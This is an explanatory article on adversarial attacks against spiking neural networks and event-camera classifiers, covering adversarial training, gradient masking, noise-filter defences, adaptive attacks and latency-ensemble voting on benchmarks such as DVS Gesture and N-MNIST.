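# Adversarial training for spiking networks and event-camera classifiers, and how it fares against adaptive attackers

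## Event cameras, spiking networks and adversarial training

An event camera is an image sensor in which each pixel reports changes in brightness as they happen, instead of the whole sensor taking pictures at intervals. A spiking neural network (SNN) is a neural network whose units exchange brief all-or-nothing pulses, called spikes, instead of the continuous numbers used in an ordinary network. Engineers often pair the two to save power, because both do little work while the scene is still. Amir, Taba and colleagues, in *A Low Power, Fully Event-Based Gesture Recognition System*, connected an event camera to TrueNorth, an IBM chip with a million spiking neurons. The system recognised hand gestures about a tenth of a second after they began, and the chip drew less than 200 milliwatts.

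As with other deep learning models, an attacker can make a classifier for event data give a wrong answer by slightly changing its input. The main defence is adversarial training, in which the network learns from inputs that an attack has altered. It is hard to measure how well this works on spiking networks, partly because spikes interfere with the gradients that both the attack and the training need.

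### From light to event grids

Each pixel of an event camera works independently. It stores the logarithm of the brightness at its last event and keeps comparing the current value with the stored one. When the difference reaches a threshold, the pixel emits an event and stores the new value. Gallego, Delbrück and colleagues (2019), in *Event-based Vision*, give the condition for an event at pixel $\mathbf{x}$ and time $t$, leaving noise aside, as

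$$L(\mathbf{x},t) - L(\mathbf{x},t-\Delta t) = p\,C,$$

where $L$ is the log brightness, $\Delta t$ the time since the pixel's last event, $C$ the threshold and $p$ the polarity: $+1$ if the pixel got brighter (an ON event), $-1$ if it got darker (an OFF event). The event itself is just the pixel's two coordinates, a timestamp in microseconds and the polarity.

Typical event cameras allow thresholds between a 10% and a 50% change in illumination. A 20% threshold is a change of about 0.18 in the natural logarithm of brightness. If the light on a pixel doubles, its log brightness rises by 0.69, so the pixel emits three ON events and the remainder counts towards the next one. The number of events is the same whether the pixel starts dim or bright, which is partly why these sensors work in anything from moonlight to daylight. A motionless camera facing a motionless scene under steady light emits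 only noise, which is always present and grows quickly if the user sets the threshold too low.

Standard network software requires arrays of fixed size, but a list of events can be any length. Researchers therefore cut a recording into $T$ time bins and count the events in each bin for each pixel and polarity. The result is an event grid with $T \times 2 \times H \times W$ cells for a sensor of height $H$ and width $W$. An integer grid keeps the counts, whereas a binary grid records only whether a cell received any event. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used ten bins in *Time Is All It Takes*, so a recording from a 128 by 128 pixel sensor became a grid of 327,680 cells. In *Adversarial Attacks on Spiking Convolutional Neural Networks for Event-based Vision*, Büchel, Lenz and colleagues (2021) cut 300-millisecond recordings into 60 bins and capped every cell at one event. If the bins are so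 short that no cell collects two events, the binary and integer grids are identical.

Binning discards the order of events within each bin, and a binary grid also discards how many there were. Binning matters for attacks too, because most of them alter the grid rather than the camera's event stream. To try their attacks on a physical neuromorphic chip, which takes events as input and does not use time bins, Büchel and colleagues first had to compare the attacked grid with the original, find the cells where the attack had added something, and write those additions back into the list of events.

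### The spiking neuron and its missing derivative

Most of the networks in this field consist of leaky integrate-and-fire (LIF) neurons. Such a neuron has one internal number, the membrane potential, which rises with incoming spikes and leaks away between them. In discrete time, Yu and colleagues write the potential $u_i$ and the output spike $s_i$ of neuron $i$ as

$$u_i[t] = \tau\,u_i[t-1]\,(1-s_i[t-1]) + \sum_j W_{ij}\,s_j[t] + b_i, \qquad s_i[t] = H(u_i[t]-V_{\text{th}}).$$

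The first term is what remains of the old potential after the leak, with $\tau$ between 0 and 1. The factor $(1-s_i[t-1])$ resets the potential to zero if the neuron spiked at the previous step. The sum adds the spikes $s_j$ from the layer below, each multiplied by its weight $W_{ij}$, and $b_i$ is a constant bias. $H$ is the Heaviside step function, which is 1 when the potential has reached the threshold $V_{\text{th}}$ and 0 otherwise.

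If $\tau$ is 0.5, the threshold is 1 and the neuron receives a steady input of 0.6, its potential goes from 0.6 to 0.9 to 1.05, which crosses the threshold. The neuron then spikes and resets, so it spikes at every third step. Raising the input to 0.61 or 0.65 changes the potentials a little but not the timing of the spikes, and the same is true of any steady input between about 0.572 and 0.666. Just above that range, the neuron abruptly switches to spiking at every second step.

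So the output is flat almost everywhere and jumps at a few points, which prevents ordinary training from working. Gradient descent adjusts each weight according to how a slight change in it would affect the loss. This effect is calculated by multiplying derivatives along the path from the weight to the output, so a single zero makes the whole product zero. *Surrogate Gradient Learning in Spiking Neural Networks* (Neftci, Mostafa and Zenke, 2019) points out that the derivative of the spike function is zero everywhere except at the threshold, where it is ill defined.

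The usual remedy is a surrogate gradient. In the forward pass the network runs with real spikes. In the backward pass, wherever the derivative of $H$ would appear, the software puts in the derivative of a smooth function. One common choice is the arctangent surrogate, which Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness for Spiking Neural Networks*, write as

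$$g(x) = \frac{\alpha}{2\left[1+\left(\frac{\pi}{2}\alpha x\right)^2\right]}, \qquad x = u - V_{\text{th}},$$

where $\alpha$ sets how sharp the peak is. With $\alpha = 2$ the surrogate equals 1 at the threshold, 0.29 at a distance of 0.5 and 0.09 at a distance of 1. A neuron close to spiking thus passes on most of the error signal and a neuron far from spiking passes on little (sometimes so little that an attacker has almost nothing to follow).

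A neuron's potential at each time step depends on its potential at the step before, so training has to propagate errors back through time as well as through the layers. Backpropagation through time does this by making one copy of the network per time step, all with the same weights, and treating the chain of copies as a single deep network. The gradients it computes are exact apart from the surrogate, but memory use grows with the number of neurons times the number of steps.

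The backward pass can compute gradients for the input as well as the weights. The gradient for each cell of the input grid estimates how the loss would change if that pixel had produced more or fewer events in that time bin. An attacker wants this estimate, and can compute it with the same approximation that the designer used for training.

Two papers can use the same threshold value for quite different neurons, because their equations differ. Wang and colleagues multiply the incoming signal by one minus the leak factor, Neftci and colleagues first let the input build up in a separate decaying current, and Büchel and colleagues use neurons with no leak.

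### Adversarial examples and what the attacker may change

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly and on purpose so that the classifier gets it wrong. For a classifier $f$, an input $x$ with true label $y$ and a loss $\mathcal{L}$ that grows as the answer gets worse, the attacker looks for a change $\delta$ that solves

$$\max_{\delta}\ \mathcal{L}(f(x+\delta),\,y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon.$$

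Here $\varepsilon$ is the perturbation budget and $p$ determines how the perturbation's size is measured. In this form the attack is untargeted, so any wrong answer counts as success, whereas a targeted attack aims for a particular one.

A white-box attacker has the network's weights and can compute gradients through it. A black-box attacker lacks this access and must either send inputs and observe the answers, or build adversarial examples on a substitute network and hope they also fool the target. Black-box attacks can be much weaker, so testing a defence only against them can overstate its robustness. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained an ordinary network to resist attacks on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. It classified 46% of the test images correctly under their strongest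 white-box attack and more than 64% under black-box and transfer attacks.

Three budgets recur in work on event data. The L-infinity budget limits the largest change to any single cell, the L1 budget limits the sum of all changes, and the L0 budget limits how many cells change at all. On an integer grid they rank the same tampering very differently:

| Change to an integer grid | L-infinity | L1 | L0 |
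|---|---|---|---|
| Add one event to each of 50 cells | 1 | 50 | 50 |
| Add 50 events to a single cell | 50 | 50 | 1 |
| Move one event into the next time bin | 1 | 2 | 2 |

On a binary grid, a cell can only flip between 0 and 1, so the L1 and L0 sizes of a perturbation are equal. An L-infinity budget below 1 forbids every flip, and a budget of 1 lets the attacker rewrite the entire recording. For this reason, Yu and colleagues describe L-infinity as the common choice for integer grids and L0 as the better fit for binary ones.

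The size of an L0 budget means little without the number of events in the recording. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, 4,000 altered spikes make up 2.45% of a gesture recording, while 400 make up 14.2% of a recording of a handwritten digit.

Attacks taken directly from image research can make fractional changes to the input. A pixel in a photograph can go from 0.37 to 0.38, but an event camera cannot report 2.03 events. Büchel and colleagues therefore rounded the attacked input to whole numbers at every iteration. An attack without a similar step tests the network on inputs that its sensor could never produce. The results may still be informative about the network, but they are less informative about the danger to a deployed system.

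### Projected gradient descent

The standard attack under an L-infinity budget is projected gradient descent (PGD). It runs as follows.

1. Start from the clean input and add a random amount between $-\varepsilon$ and $+\varepsilon$ to every cell.
2. Run the network and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input.
3. Keep only the sign of the gradient in each cell, and move the cell by a fixed step $\alpha$ in that direction, which should raise the loss.
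4. Bring any cell that has strayed more than $\varepsilon$ from its clean value back to the edge of the permitted range. This is the projection.
5. Repeat from the second step for a set number of iterations.

As a formula, with $\Pi$ for the projection and $k$ for the iteration (this $\alpha$ is a step size and has nothing to do with the sharpness of a surrogate):

$$x^{(k+1)} = \Pi\!\left(x^{(k)} + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(f(x^{(k)}),y)\right).$$

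For example, a cell might have a clean value of 0.50, a budget of 0.10 and a step of 0.04. If the random start puts it at 0.47 and the gradient stays positive, the first three steps move it to 0.51, 0.55 and 0.59. The fourth would take it to 0.63, so the projection returns it to 0.60. The older fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step of full size $\varepsilon$ from the clean input, so it needs little computation but is a weak attack.

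Binary grids need a different procedure because their cells hold only 0 or 1 and can't change by a step of 0.04. Yu and colleagues describe the common approach, which is to score each cell by how much flipping it would raise the loss, then flip the highest-scoring cells up to the L0 budget.

Mądry and colleagues tested how reliably PGD finds adversarial examples by restarting it from 100,000 random points around each of a handful of images. They found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers, and conjectured that a network which withstands PGD will withstand any attack that relies on gradients alone. Their networks had real gradients, whereas PGD on a spiking network follows a surrogate gradient, which makes a failed attack harder to interpret. There may be no adversarial example within the budget, or the surrogate gradient may have been too uninformative for PGD to find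 one. The second case is called gradient masking, and it makes a network look robust even though adversarial examples exist.

### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Ordinary training picks the weights $\theta$ that minimise the average loss on the training data. Adversarial training minimises the average of the worst loss that an attacker could cause:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\ \max_{\delta \in S}\ \mathcal{L}(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y)\right],$$

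where $S$ is the set of changes that the budget permits. Mądry and colleagues put the method in this form, and it splits neatly into two jobs. The inner maximisation holds the weights still and searches for the worst permitted version of each training input, usually with PGD. The outer minimisation takes those altered inputs with their original labels and updates the weights in the usual way. Then the inner search starts afresh, since an input that fooled the network a moment ago may not fool the updated one.

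Adversarial training with ten PGD steps takes much more computing time than standard training, because each weight update needs about eleven forward and backward passes instead of one. In a spiking network, each pass also runs through all the time steps. Mądry and colleagues also found that robust networks need considerably more capacity than networks that only have to handle clean inputs.

If the worst-case loss for an input is small, no permitted change can fool the network on that input. This guarantee makes the formula attractive, but it has two limits. It covers only the changes in $S$, so training against small changes to event counts does not ensure robustness to shifts in timing. It also holds only if the inner search finds the maximum or comes close, and PGD does not prove that it does. If the search is weak, the network learns to resist a weak attack, and the training loss can be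 low even though stronger attacks might still succeed.

Making a classifier more robust also tends to reduce its accuracy on clean inputs. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, illustrate this with a toy problem in which inputs lie on a line and the correct class alternates every $\varepsilon$. The ideal classifier makes no mistakes on clean inputs, but every input is within $\varepsilon$ of the other class, so an attacker can make it fail every time. A classifier that gives every input the same answer has a lower robust error, because it is wrong half the time and no attack can change its answer.

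Their analysis splits the robust error into the natural error, which counts inputs that the classifier gets wrong without any attack, and the boundary error, which counts inputs that it gets right but that lie close enough to the decision boundary for a permitted change to push them across. TRADES, the training method they built on this split, has one term for each part. *SORA* (2026), a paper on faster adversarial training, gives the version for many classes, here with $\beta$ for the weight of the second term:

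$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\mathcal{L}(f_\theta(x),\,y) + \beta \max_{\delta \in S} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f_\theta(x)\,\|\,f_\theta(x+\delta)\big)\right].$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean input. The second uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another, to penalise the network when its output on the attacked input differs from its output on the clean one. The inner search looks for the input change that moves the output most, so it needs no label. The search has to start at random because the divergence and its gradient are both zero at the clean input.

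A larger $\beta$ in TRADES increases robustness but lowers clean accuracy. *SORA* uses 6, the value Zhang and colleagues recommended for CIFAR-10, and runs ten PGD steps in the inner search. In Zhang and colleagues' own white-box comparison, TRADES reached a robust accuracy of about 57%, compared with at most 47% for a set of earlier defences. Wang and colleagues also use TRADES to train spiking networks.

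### Fixed and adaptive attacks

*Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) defines an adaptive attack as one designed to fool a specific defence. Such an attack might, for instance, exploit a known gap in a noise filter. A fixed attack follows a procedure chosen without regard to the defence. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) used adaptive attacks to circumvent thirteen published defences, even though the defenders had tried to run adaptive tests themselves. No single strategy would have beaten all thirteen, so passing any one standard test, including PGD, is weaker evidence of robustness than it seems.

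### The benchmark recordings

Four public datasets supply nearly all the evidence on event data.

| Dataset | Sensor area (pixels) | Classes | Recordings | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-MNIST | 34 × 34 | 10 | 70,000 | 10% |
| DVS Gesture | 128 × 128 | 11 | 1,342 | about 9% |
| CIFAR10-DVS | 128 × 128 | 10 | 10,000 | 10% |
| N-Caltech101 | up to 240 × 180 | 101 | 8,709 | about 1% |

Orchard, Jayawant and colleagues (2015) made N-MNIST from the MNIST set of handwritten digits (*Converting Static Image Datasets to Spiking Neuromorphic Datasets Using Saccades*). They showed each digit on a monitor and turned an event camera in front of it in three small movements of 100 milliseconds each. *Skimming Digits* notes that the digits measure 28 by 28 pixels and that the recordings are larger to leave room for the movement. An average recording holds about 4,170 events.

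N-MNIST is an easy dataset, on which Yu and colleagues' spiking networks all exceed 99% accuracy. The camera movement is the same for every digit, so timing probably adds little information beyond the digit's shape. Büchel and colleagues trained an ordinary network on N-MNIST recordings summed over their whole length, copied the weights into a spiking network and still got 85% accuracy.

The same team used the same apparatus to record N-Caltech101 from photographs of 100 kinds of object plus a background class. An average recording holds around 115,000 events. Class sizes range from 31 recordings for inline skates to 800 for aeroplanes. The 1% chance level assumes that every class counts equally. Without that weighting, a classifier that always answered "aeroplane" would be right about 9% of the time on the full set.

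Li, Liu and colleagues (2017) made *CIFAR10-DVS* by keeping the camera still and moving images on a monitor. They took 1,000 CIFAR-10 images from each class, enlarged them and slid them around a closed diagonal loop. The photographs have cluttered backgrounds, and classifying them is much harder than classifying digits. Yu and colleagues' networks score between 78% and 83% on this dataset.

Only DVS Gesture shows real movement. Amir and colleagues filmed 29 people making hand and arm gestures under three kinds of lighting, for about six seconds per gesture, and set aside six of the people for testing. Some classes differ only in direction, such as clockwise and counterclockwise arm rotations, so a classifier has to use the order of events. This makes the dataset the most interesting of the four for spiking networks, but it is small. Yu and colleagues test on 288 recordings, so each recording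 counts for 0.35 percentage points of accuracy, and a gap of one or two points between two defences is a difference of only a few recordings.

### Converting between the two measures of success

Some papers report how often the attack succeeds and others how often the network survives. Clean accuracy is the share of all test inputs that the network classifies correctly without an attack, and robust accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly under a stated attack. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacked inputs that end up misclassified. Büchel and colleagues and Yu and colleagues both count it only among inputs that the network had classified correctly beforehand. With that way of counting,

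$$\text{robust accuracy} = \text{clean accuracy} \times (1 - \text{ASR}).$$

Suppose a network has a clean accuracy of 80% and an attack on it has an attack success rate (ASR) of 75%. Out of 100 test inputs, the network classifies 80 correctly, and the attack turns 60 of those into errors. The network still classifies 20 correctly, so its robust accuracy is 20%. The 20 inputs it misclassified before the attack remain errors because the attacker can leave them unchanged.

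Converting ASR to robust accuracy helps prevent a common misreading. A network with a clean accuracy of 40% and an ASR of 50% also has a robust accuracy of 20%. Its ASR alone makes it look much more robust than the first network, but it is only as accurate under attack and half as accurate otherwise. Adversarial training often lowers clean accuracy, so comparing ASR before and after training can lead to the same misreading.

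Both figures must refer to the same network, attack and budget. Sampling also adds uncertainty, because attacks are slow and researchers often run them on only part of the test set. Yu and colleagues attack 100 correctly classified recordings from CIFAR10-DVS. An ASR of 75% on a sample that size has a standard error of roughly 4 percentage points. In the example above, the robust accuracy would then be 20%, give or take 3 or 4 percentage points.

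## Noise filters and the attacker who knows the defence

Engineers already use filters to remove noise from an event camera's output. The events an attacker adds are also a kind of noise, so a filter might remove them too, and it can be placed in front of a classifier without any retraining. *R-SNN* (Marchisio, Pira and colleagues, 2021) found that a filter restored nearly all the accuracy lost to an attack, even when the attacker knew about the filter. But *DVS-Attacks* (Marchisio, Pira and colleagues, 2021) showed that much cruder attacks get past the same filter.

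Both papers use a four-layer spiking network for DVS Gesture and a two-layer one for N-MNIST. Without an attack or a filter, the networks correctly classify 92.04% of 264 gesture recordings and 95% of the digits.

### Two filters with opposite blind spots

The background activity filter drops isolated events. When something really moves, neighbouring pixels usually fire at about the same time, whereas thermal noise and leakage current set off pixels one by one. The filter keeps a table with one entry per pixel. When an event arrives, the filter writes its timestamp into the entries of the surrounding pixels, up to a distance $s$, but not into the entry of the pixel that produced it. Each entry therefore holds the last time that a neighbour fired. If the event's own timestamp is later than its pixel's entry by more than $t$, the filter drops the event. With $t = 5$, an event at time 103 survives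 if a neighbour fired at time 100 and disappears if the last neighbouring event came at time 60. Larger values of $s$ and $t$ make the filter more lenient. (The running text of both papers gives the comparison the wrong way round, but the pseudocode is right.)

The mask filter counts the events at each pixel over the whole recording and deletes all events from any pixel whose count exceeds a threshold $T$. A lower $T$ makes the filter stricter.

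Two adjacent pixels that fire constantly will pass the background activity filter, because each always has a recently active neighbour. Sparse, isolated events will pass the mask filter.

*DVS-Attacks* tests the filters against five attacks. The Sparse attack uses gradients to alter a chosen subset of time bins, repeatedly adjusting the change to lower the probability of the correct class. The Frame attack doesn't use the network. It switches on every pixel along the border, in both polarities, for the whole recording. The other three only need to run the network and see its answer. The Corner attack switches on two pixels in one corner, tries the other corners if the network still answers correctly, and then enlarges the patch. The Dash attack switches on two adjacent pixels and moves them around the picture until the network makes a mistake. The fifth attack is a variant of Dash designed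 to evade the mask filter.

The table gives accuracy on DVS Gesture, with the background activity filter at whichever setting worked best against each attack.

| Attack | No filter | Background activity filter | Mask filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.04% | slightly lower | over 20 points lower at T = 25 |
| Sparse | 15.15% | over 90% | high from T = 50 upwards |
| Frame | 9.85% | little improvement | high at large T |
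| Corner | 0% | 15.15% | high at large T |
| Dash | 0% | 28.41% | high at large T |
| Mask-filter-aware Dash (limit of 50 bins per pixel) | 7.95% | 59.09% | 71.21% at T = 25, below 23.5% when T exceeds 50 |

Without a filter, the first four attacks reduce accuracy on N-MNIST to 4%, 8%, 0% and 0%. The filters succeed and fail in much the same cases.

The figures for the background activity filter are too favourable because they use the best setting for each attack, whereas a user has to choose one setting without knowing which attack is coming. The best setting is $s=1$, $t=5$ against Corner, $s=1$, $t=10$ against Dash and $s=3$, $t=1$ against the mask-filter-aware version.

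In *R-SNN*, the attacker ran the gradient-based attack through the background activity filter, treating it as the first stage of the network. Accuracy stayed at 91.67% on gestures, one fewer correct recording than on clean data, and at 94% on N-MNIST. Marchisio and colleagues concluded that this kind of attack can't overcome the filter. But the filter keeps or deletes each event by comparing a number with a threshold, so, like a spike, it has no useful derivative, and the paper describes no substitute for one. The Corner and Dash attacks use no gradients and easily beat the same filter. The two papers don't hold the attacks to a common budget, so the comparison isn't strict, but it suggests that the filter kept the gradient-based attack from finding adversarial examples rather than removing them.

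### Getting past the mask filter

The mask filter defeats Frame, Corner and Dash because they keep the same pixels switched on throughout, so those pixels collect far more events than any others. They also tend to be near the edge of the picture, where the filter can delete them without removing any of the hand in the middle.

Marchisio and colleagues therefore changed Dash so that no pixel stands out. The new version uses only one polarity. It switches on a pair of pixels for a limited number of time bins, $th$, then moves to the next pair in the row, so it looks like a short dash sliding across the picture. In a recording of 300 bins, the original attack would give each of its two pixels 600 events. With a limit of 50, the new one would spread its events over six pairs and give each pixel only 50. A mask filter with $T$ above 50 would leave all of these events in place, except at pixels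 that already had many events.

Whenever $T$ is greater than $th$, accuracy falls below 23.5% on DVS Gesture and below 2% on N-MNIST. The defender can lower $T$, but this makes the mask filter stricter, so it also deletes the pixels where the hand moves most. With $th = 50$ and $T = 25$, accuracy on DVS Gesture is 71.21%, which is 20.83 points below the clean figure and is the "more than 20%" loss that the paper reports. A filter with $T = 25$ lowers accuracy by over 20 points even on unattacked recordings, so the filter itself causes nearly all of this loss. On N-MNIST, with $th = 10$, accuracy drops by at least 65 points even at the filter's best setting, to 30% at most.

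In these figures, the defender tunes $T$ after the attack's limit is fixed. An attacker who knew that $T$ was 25 could choose a limit below it, so even 71% may be too optimistic.

### How many events the attacks add

Büchel and colleagues later criticised *DVS-Attacks* for not reporting how many events its attacks add or remove. They reimplemented the Sparse attack and found that it changed a median of 227,343 cells in a DVS Gesture recording and about 32,300 in an N-MNIST recording. The N-MNIST figure is almost eight times the number of events in an average recording, which they attributed to missing bounds and rounding. Their own attack, SpikeFool, searches for very small sets of changes. It succeeded more often and needed 256 changes on N-MNIST and between 116 and 311 on DVS Gesture.

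That is hard to reconcile with the description of Sparse as the stealthiest of the five attacks. The filter results also suggest a large perturbation. A mask filter with $T = 50$ only affects pixels with more than 50 events, so if it restores accuracy, the attack must have added many events to individual pixels.

The criticism applies to some of the attacks much more than others. The border of an N-MNIST recording has 132 pixels, so with 60 time bins and two polarities the Frame attack fills 15,840 cells. With the same binning, Dash fills 240, about as few as SpikeFool changes. Büchel and colleagues object to Dash and Corner for a different reason, that brute-force search scales badly to large inputs. Raptis and Stratigopoulos (2025), in *Input-Specific and Universal Adversarial Attack Generation for Spiking Neural Networks*, likewise class them as trial and error and consider that approach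 ineffective because an attacker has limited time to search. Search time matters more for attacking a live camera than for judging the filter, since an input that fools the network exists however long it takes to find. An attack that adds fewer events may also be harder to filter. Yu and colleagues move existing events in time without adding any, which leaves the mask filter's counts unchanged.

### The same mistake in image classification

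Researchers on image classifiers had already seen many defences fail in this way. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a major machine-learning conference, all with claims of white-box robustness. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, the paper's term for gradient masking that follows from the way the defence is built. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner broke six of the seven completely and one partly. The two they couldn't break were both forms of adversarial training, including the method of Mądry and colleagues, which kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

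Two years later, Tramèr and colleagues broke all thirteen of the newer defences they examined. By then, nearly every new defence came with a test against an adaptive attack, compared with almost none in 2017. But many of these tests reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defence, without adapting it to the new one.

Most of the successful attacks used a few standard techniques. One deals with steps that have no useful derivative, such as a filter. Suppose the defence first cleans the input with a function $g$ and then applies a classifier $f$. If cleaning changes the input only a little, so that $g(x) \approx x$, the attacker can run the real filter in the forward pass and pretend in the backward pass that it did nothing:

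$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat{x}} \approx \nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}.$$

Athalye and colleagues call the general method Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation. It replaces a step that is hard or impossible to differentiate with a smooth approximation, in the backward pass only, just as a surrogate gradient does for spikes. This might not be enough by itself to defeat the background activity filter, which would still delete any isolated event the attacker added. The attacker would also have to add events in neighbouring pairs, which Dash happens to do.

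Athalye and colleagues' attack on thermometer encoding is relevant to event data because that defence also turns the input into zeros and ones. With ten levels, it replaces a pixel value of 0.66 with six ones followed by four zeros. Its designers built an attack for these discrete inputs, used it for adversarial training and reported a robust accuracy of 80% on CIFAR-10. Athalye and colleagues replaced the encoding's hard steps with ramps in the backward pass and cut that accuracy to 30%. A network adversarially trained without the encoding kept about 50% accuracy under the same perturbation budget. The network with the encoding was less robust because it had trained against a weak attack.

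For randomised defences, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws. If $t$ is a random transformation of the input, then

$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_t[f(t(x))] = \mathbb{E}_t[\nabla_x f(t(x))] \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla_x f(t_i(x)).$$

One of the nine defences resized each image at random and padded it to a standard size. Its designers reported 32.8% accuracy under their strongest attack and dismissed a stronger one as computationally impossible. An attack that averaged over the random transformations reduced accuracy to zero.

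Averaging gradients can also help an attacker when the defence has no randomness. Tramèr and colleagues tested a network that keeps only the largest activations in each layer and sets the rest to zero. Its loss is flat over tiny regions and jumps between them, much as a spiking neuron's output does, so the gradient at any single point is nearly useless. They averaged gradients over 20,000 random points near each image, which cut the adversarially trained version's accuracy from a reported 50% to 0.16%.

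Sometimes an attack fails because of the loss function it tries to increase. Another of the thirteen defences combined several networks through an error-correcting code, and its designers reported 57% accuracy. The defence passed the outputs through a chain of exponentials and logarithms that made the gradients numerically unstable. Tramèr and colleagues removed the unstable operations and used a loss based on the gap between class scores, which reduced accuracy to below 20%. Targeting each wrong class in turn, with five random starts for each, reduced it to below 5%.

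Other attacks had stopped too early. An ensemble of networks trained to disagree with one another had a reported accuracy of 48% against ten attack steps. Tripling the step size lowered this to 26%. Increasing the number of steps to 50 lowered it to 20%, 250 steps lowered it to 10%, and three repeats from new starting points lowered it to 7%. A different kind of attack, which starts from a heavily altered image and works back towards the original, succeeded on the remaining images.

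### Warning signs of gradient masking

Athalye and colleagues list five results that should make a reader suspicious of a claimed defence:

- A single-step attack does better than an iterative one, which suggests that the iterative attack is getting stuck.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box attack, although the white-box attacker has strictly more information.
- An attack with no limit on the size of the change still fails on some inputs.
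- Random search finds adversarial examples where a gradient attack finds none.
- A much larger budget hardly raises the success rate.

The defence based on an error-correcting code showed the third of these signs. Its reported accuracy was still nearly 40% with a budget of 0.5 on pixel values between 0 and 1, which is enough to turn every image the same flat grey. Its designers cited the falling accuracy curve as evidence against gradient masking, but the curve should have reached zero. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of adversarial attacks in voting, reports the same sign: one iterative attack left a network with 16% accuracy even when it could change every pixel to any value. The researchers recognised the problem and went on to refine a different attack.

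In the filter experiments, the clearest sign of gradient masking is that Corner and Dash succeeded where the filter-aware gradient attack failed. *R-SNN* also reports that the attack did most of its damage in the first iteration and gained little from later ones, so it may not have been searching effectively even without a filter. A defence that shows none of the five signs may still not work, and spiking networks can mask gradients without any filter.

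### A recent re-evaluation

The pattern has persisted with a defence called Ensemble Everything Everywhere. It makes several copies of an image at different resolutions, adds noise to them, and combines predictions from several layers of one network. Unusually, attacks on it produce changes that look like the attacker's target class, which many researchers associate with real robustness. It also did well against AutoAttack, a standard package of strong attacks.

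Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) found in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* that the defence's randomness and its rule for combining predictions masked the gradients. They computed their attack on a copy of the network that took a simple average of the predictions instead, then tested the altered images on the real defence. The table shows accuracy on 100 test images from CIFAR-10 and 100 from CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred classes. Each row from the fourth onwards adds to the attack in the row above.

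| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Computed on the copy with a simple average | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Gradients averaged over the randomness | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More averaging, more steps and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

None of these techniques was new. In the first version of the evaluation, the attack mistakenly made changes up to ten times larger than the budget allowed. One of the defence's designers found the bug, and the figures above come from the corrected version. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues now recommend saving the altered images to disk and checking them with a separate program.

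In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) count more than thirty published defences that later analysis found ineffective. They built a benchmark that asks AI agents to break defences for image classifiers without human help. In the conference version, the agents together broke 37% of the real research implementations and 87% of simplified versions written as exercises. These results bear on an earlier claim by Tramèr and colleagues that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. The agents ran on 2025 models, and newer ones would probably do better, so a defender can't count on adaptive attacks remaining slow, expert work.

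Adversarial training has held up best in these re-evaluations, though it scales poorly to large models, as *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) notes.

### Voting across latencies

*Self-Ensemble as Defense for Event-Based Adversarial Attack against Spiking Neural Networks* (Li, 2025) describes a newer defence. It divides a recording into time bins several times, using a different number of bins each time, then runs the same network on each version and combines the answers. Li calls the number of bins the latency, since a network that takes more bins needs more steps to answer. A spiking network can use the same weights for any number of steps, and Li trains it on several latencies from the start. The method needs neither adversarial training nor extra recordings.

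The defence works because existing attacks target one latency. Suppose an attacker alters a 200-millisecond recording using a grid of ten bins. An event added to the second bin can fall anywhere between 20 and 40 milliseconds, and the exact moment makes no difference to that grid. If the defender also uses twenty bins, the event lands in either the third or the fourth, and the attacker hasn't worked out which would do more harm. The attack may then fool the network at ten bins but fail at the other latencies, so the majority vote is still correct. Li reports that existing attacks fail against the ensemble and that the ensemble doesn't reduce performance.

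An attacker who knows about the vote would optimise over all the latencies together. Writing $B_n(x)$ for the grid with $n$ bins, the attacker would look for a change to the event stream that solves

$$\max_{\delta}\ \mathbb{E}_{n}\left[\mathcal{L}\big(f(B_n(x+\delta)),\,y\big)\right],$$

which is the averaging method for randomised defences with a random latency in place of a random transformation. Du, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Raw Event-Based Adversarial Attacks for Spiking Neural Networks with Configurable Latencies*, describe an attack of this kind. It changes the raw event stream, treats the spikes as continuous values during the search and samples different latencies as it goes. They report higher success rates than earlier attacks across various latencies on N-MNIST, CIFAR10-DVS, N-Caltech101 and DVS Gesture.

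Li describes tests only against attacks that target particular frame numbers, and leaves other evolving attacks to future work. Du and colleagues report success at various latencies but do not report a test against a vote. The ensemble's robustness to an attacker who optimises over latencies therefore remains unproven.

Attacks that succeed at separate latencies would also defeat the vote if the same altered recording worked at all of them. Suppose one set of altered recordings fools the network on 80% of inputs at each of three latencies. However the failures overlap, at least two of the three answers are then wrong on at least 70% of inputs, so the correct class has no majority on those inputs.

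The precedents from image classification are discouraging. Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen defences, one of which took a majority vote among three networks with different numerical precision. They averaged the networks' class probabilities, ran 100 steps of PGD on the average, and cut accuracy to 1.5%. Ensemble Everything Everywhere is another close precedent, since it combines several spatial resolutions much as Li combines several temporal ones. An ensemble over latencies could still be harder to fool, because the same set of events has to work in every grid at once.

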